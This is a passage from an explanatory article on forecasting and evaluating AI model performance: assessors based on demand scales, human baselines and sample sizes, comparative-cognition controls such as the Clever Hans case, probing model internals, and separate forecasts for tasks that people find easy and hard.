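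The method can't predict failures that its scales don't describe. Counting the r's in "strawberry" would presumably get low ratings on all 18, so the predictor would predict success for a model that fails because of tokenization. Two wordings of the same question would also normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one of them correctly.

### How human are the scales?

The scales depend largely on human judgement. People chose the abilities, partly because they were easy to understand, and wrote the descriptions of each level. The levels are meant to reflect how rare it is for a person to succeed. A question belongs at level 3 if at least 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would include someone who could answer it, but fewer than 95% of groups of 100 would. This means that between about 0.3% and 3% of people could answer it. Nobody has checked the levels by giving the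 questions to people, and Zhou and colleagues describe the definition as a rule of thumb.

So each scale measures difficulty for humans. The method still differs from projecting human abilities onto a model, because it doesn't assume that abilities go together as they do in people, and the model's own results determine how much each demand matters. If a model did as well on questions that demand a lot of reasoning about other minds as on those that demand none, its predictor would learn not to use that scale.

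The check on GPT-4o's ratings is weaker than it could be. Five people rated a sample of 900 questions, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good). But all five co-wrote the paper, and outsiders might have read the descriptions differently. GPT-4o was also the easiest of the 15 models to predict, so its ratings might partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. However, Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable, and ratings from DeepSeek-V3 worked about as well overall.

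Some of the predictive power has little to do with ability. Zhou and colleagues found that they could predict success fairly well from only how unusual a question is, how long it would take a competent person, and how easy the answer is to guess. They take this as a fault in the benchmarks, which reward familiarity and lucky guesses. The information is still useful to someone who only wants to know whether an answer will be right.

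### Predictors and people

Researchers use the term "assessor" for a program that predicts whether another system will succeed on individual tasks. Assessors can work without ratings, as the two based on wording do. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier work in which a small model predicted almost half of a much larger model's failures before the larger model ran.

An assessor's usefulness also depends on how many good answers it rejects. Suppose a model would get 80 out of 100 tasks right, and an assessor rejects half of the 20 failures and a tenth of the successes. A person then has to do the 18 rejected tasks, and the model gets 72 of the other 82 right, or 88% instead of 80%. If the assessor had rejected half of the successes too, the model would still be right only 80% of the time, and a person would have to do 50 tasks.

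An assessor normally needs thousands of past results from the model, which a new model doesn't have. *100 instances is all you need* avoids this problem by testing the new model on a few questions and using what is known about earlier models for the rest. This should work well if the new model fails in similar ways to the earlier ones, and badly if it has a new kind of weakness. It also isn't settled which kind of assessor is best. *PredictaBoard* (2025) compared several and found that small language models trained to predict a larger one's success weren't competitive. But in the study by Zhou and colleagues, one such model did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks.

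People seem to be much worse than trained assessors at predicting a model's performance. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people were only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. But the assessors were tested on different questions and had learned from thousands of the model's answers. An assessor might also have struggled with the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used, since ChatGPT's failures there had so little to do with difficulty. A fair comparison would use the same past results and the same new questions for both people and the assessor.

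### Comparing people and machines fairly

A human baseline is useful only if we know who took the test and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human and AI tests and, if they have no human baseline, to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Many of the details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

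Small samples are a common problem. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests finding information on the Korean web, split 60 questions among four native speakers, so only one person tried each question. GPT-5.5 got 26 of the 60 right, or 43%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With one attempt per question, we also can't tell whether a person failed because the question was hard or because they were a poor searcher. Half of the questions came from a set that the designers had optimized to make models fail, and people did better on these than on the others. An overall comparison would therefore depend on the proportion of each kind.

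A large number of attempts can also come from very few people. *Think Fast* (2026) collected 733 attempts to measure how long tasks take people, but it has only 31 records of participation and can't say how many different people they represent. If one person is unusually fast, all of that person's times will be too short. A standard correction for this is

effective attempts = attempts/(1 + (attempts per person - 1) × r)

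where r is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. If there were 31 people and r were 0.2, the 733 attempts would be worth only about 133 independent ones. Recruiting more people would help more than asking the same people to do more tasks.

Matching the test conditions for people and models also takes some thought. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 50 people with a range of models. Both groups got the same instructions, but the people played a graphical version of the task and the models got a text version. This seems fair, since each group could use the format that suited it. With extended reasoning, models matched or beat people at inference but not at sampling, so the ranking depended on both how much the models could reason and what the researchers measured.

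The right test conditions depend on the question. An employer who wants to know whether a person or an AI would do a job better should give each the tools and time they would have at work. A psychologist who wants to compare their reasoning should try to remove any advantage from tools, though she can't take away a model's exact access to its context window. In either case, the human baseline describes only the people who took the test, so a result for volunteers shouldn't be presented as a result for experts or for people in general.

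### Dogs, a horse and the car wash again

Psychologists who study animals have long dealt with subjects that pass or fail tests for unexpected reasons. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, recommend these psychologists' methods to AI researchers. In early studies, experimenters put a reward in a container, moved it out of a dog's sight, left the reward in a new place and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, which suggested that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Researchers later found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

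The opposite mistake happened with Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic and tap out the answers with its hoof. Its owner was unconsciously giving it cues. The control is to have someone who doesn't know the answer ask the question.

Adding long numbers shows how the same approach works for a language model. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, which can make it difficult for a model to line up the digits of two long numbers. A model that gets the sum wrong may be unable to add, or it may have trouble with the tokens. Researchers can test which it is by splitting the numbers differently without changing the sum. Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting them from right to left can greatly improve the results, which counts against the idea that the models can't add.

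The car wash question would need several controls:

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The short distance misleads the model | Leave out the distance |
| The answer was a matter of chance | Ask many times |
| The model has learned the answer to a famous question | Ask about collecting a receipt from the car wash, where walking is fine |

A model that recommends driving to collect the receipt may only have learned to answer "drive" when someone mentions a car wash. Its success on the original question would then be weak evidence of common sense.

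Controls are fairly easy to run on language models, which don't get bored or remember the last session, but researchers still have to write good ones. Controls rule out only the explanations researchers have thought of. Someone who had worked only with animals, for example, would have had no reason to think of tokenization.

### Looking inside the model

Two systems can give the same answers on every test so far and differ on the next one. Evidence about their internal mechanisms can help us predict which will fail. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes name objects more accurately than people do, but Voudouris and colleagues say these classifiers mostly rely on superficial features such as texture. Changes too small for a person to notice can make their accuracy collapse. Anyone who knew about this reliance could have suspected, before seeing a failure, that the classifiers would be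 less robust than people.

Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to extract a fact from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Altmeyer and colleagues extracted rough locations even from an untrained network. A better test is to change the relevant activity and see whether the model's answers change as expected. If they do, the activity affects the answers in the cases tested, though the model might handle other cases differently.

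Internal evidence hasn't yet proved better than watching what a model does for predicting its success on new tasks. Some methods use a model's internal state or output probabilities to estimate whether its answer is likely to be wrong. According to Zhou and colleagues, these methods do no better than outside assessors, and they usually require running the model first. Many also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. This finding applies only to methods for estimating uncertainty, and a full understanding of how a model does arithmetic might predict its mistakes much better. For now, internal evidence is most useful as a check. If it suggests that a model passed a test by using a shortcut, researchers know what to change in the next test.

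### Forecasting easy and hard tasks separately

A forecaster can check her intuitions by making separate forecasts for tasks that people find easy and tasks they find hard. Suppose an AI attempts 100 tasks of each kind every year. Last year it completed 55 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones, and this year it completed 70 and 50. Its failures fell by a third in both groups, from 45 to 30 and from 75 to 50. The table shows three forecasts for next year and a made-up outcome.

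| | Human-easy | Human-hard | Overall | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trend for all tasks | 73% | 73% | 73% | 17 |
| Split by intuition | 94% | 52% | 73% | 290 |
| A trend for each group | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6.5 |
| Outcome | 78% | 70% | 74% | |

The last column gives the average of the two groups' squared errors, with each error measured in percentage points. For the intuitive forecast, this is (16² + 18²)/2 = 290. If the forecaster had given only an overall figure, all three methods would have looked equally good. The separate forecasts show that her intuition put far too much weight on human difficulty. With 100 tasks in a group, chance alone can move a result by eight or nine points, so the difference between the other two forecasts means little.

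Making separate forecasts for tasks that people find easy and hard can help or hurt accuracy. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants would have done better to forecast 80% success for ChatGPT on every problem than to expect less success on the problems that people find harder. But for the first version of GPT-4, a forecast of 60% on every task would have been more than 35 percentage points too low for METR's very short tasks and more than 35 points too high for the longer ones. A forecaster should therefore base the gap between the two forecasts on how the AI has done on each group of tasks, not on how large the gap would be for a person.

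This takes more work than giving a single number. Someone has to test people on the tasks to sort them, and the forecaster has to fix the groups before she sees the results, or she could choose groups that make her forecast look good. A group's trend can also break suddenly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, scores were so close to zero that there was hardly a trend to extend, and nobody could have predicted the later jump from them.
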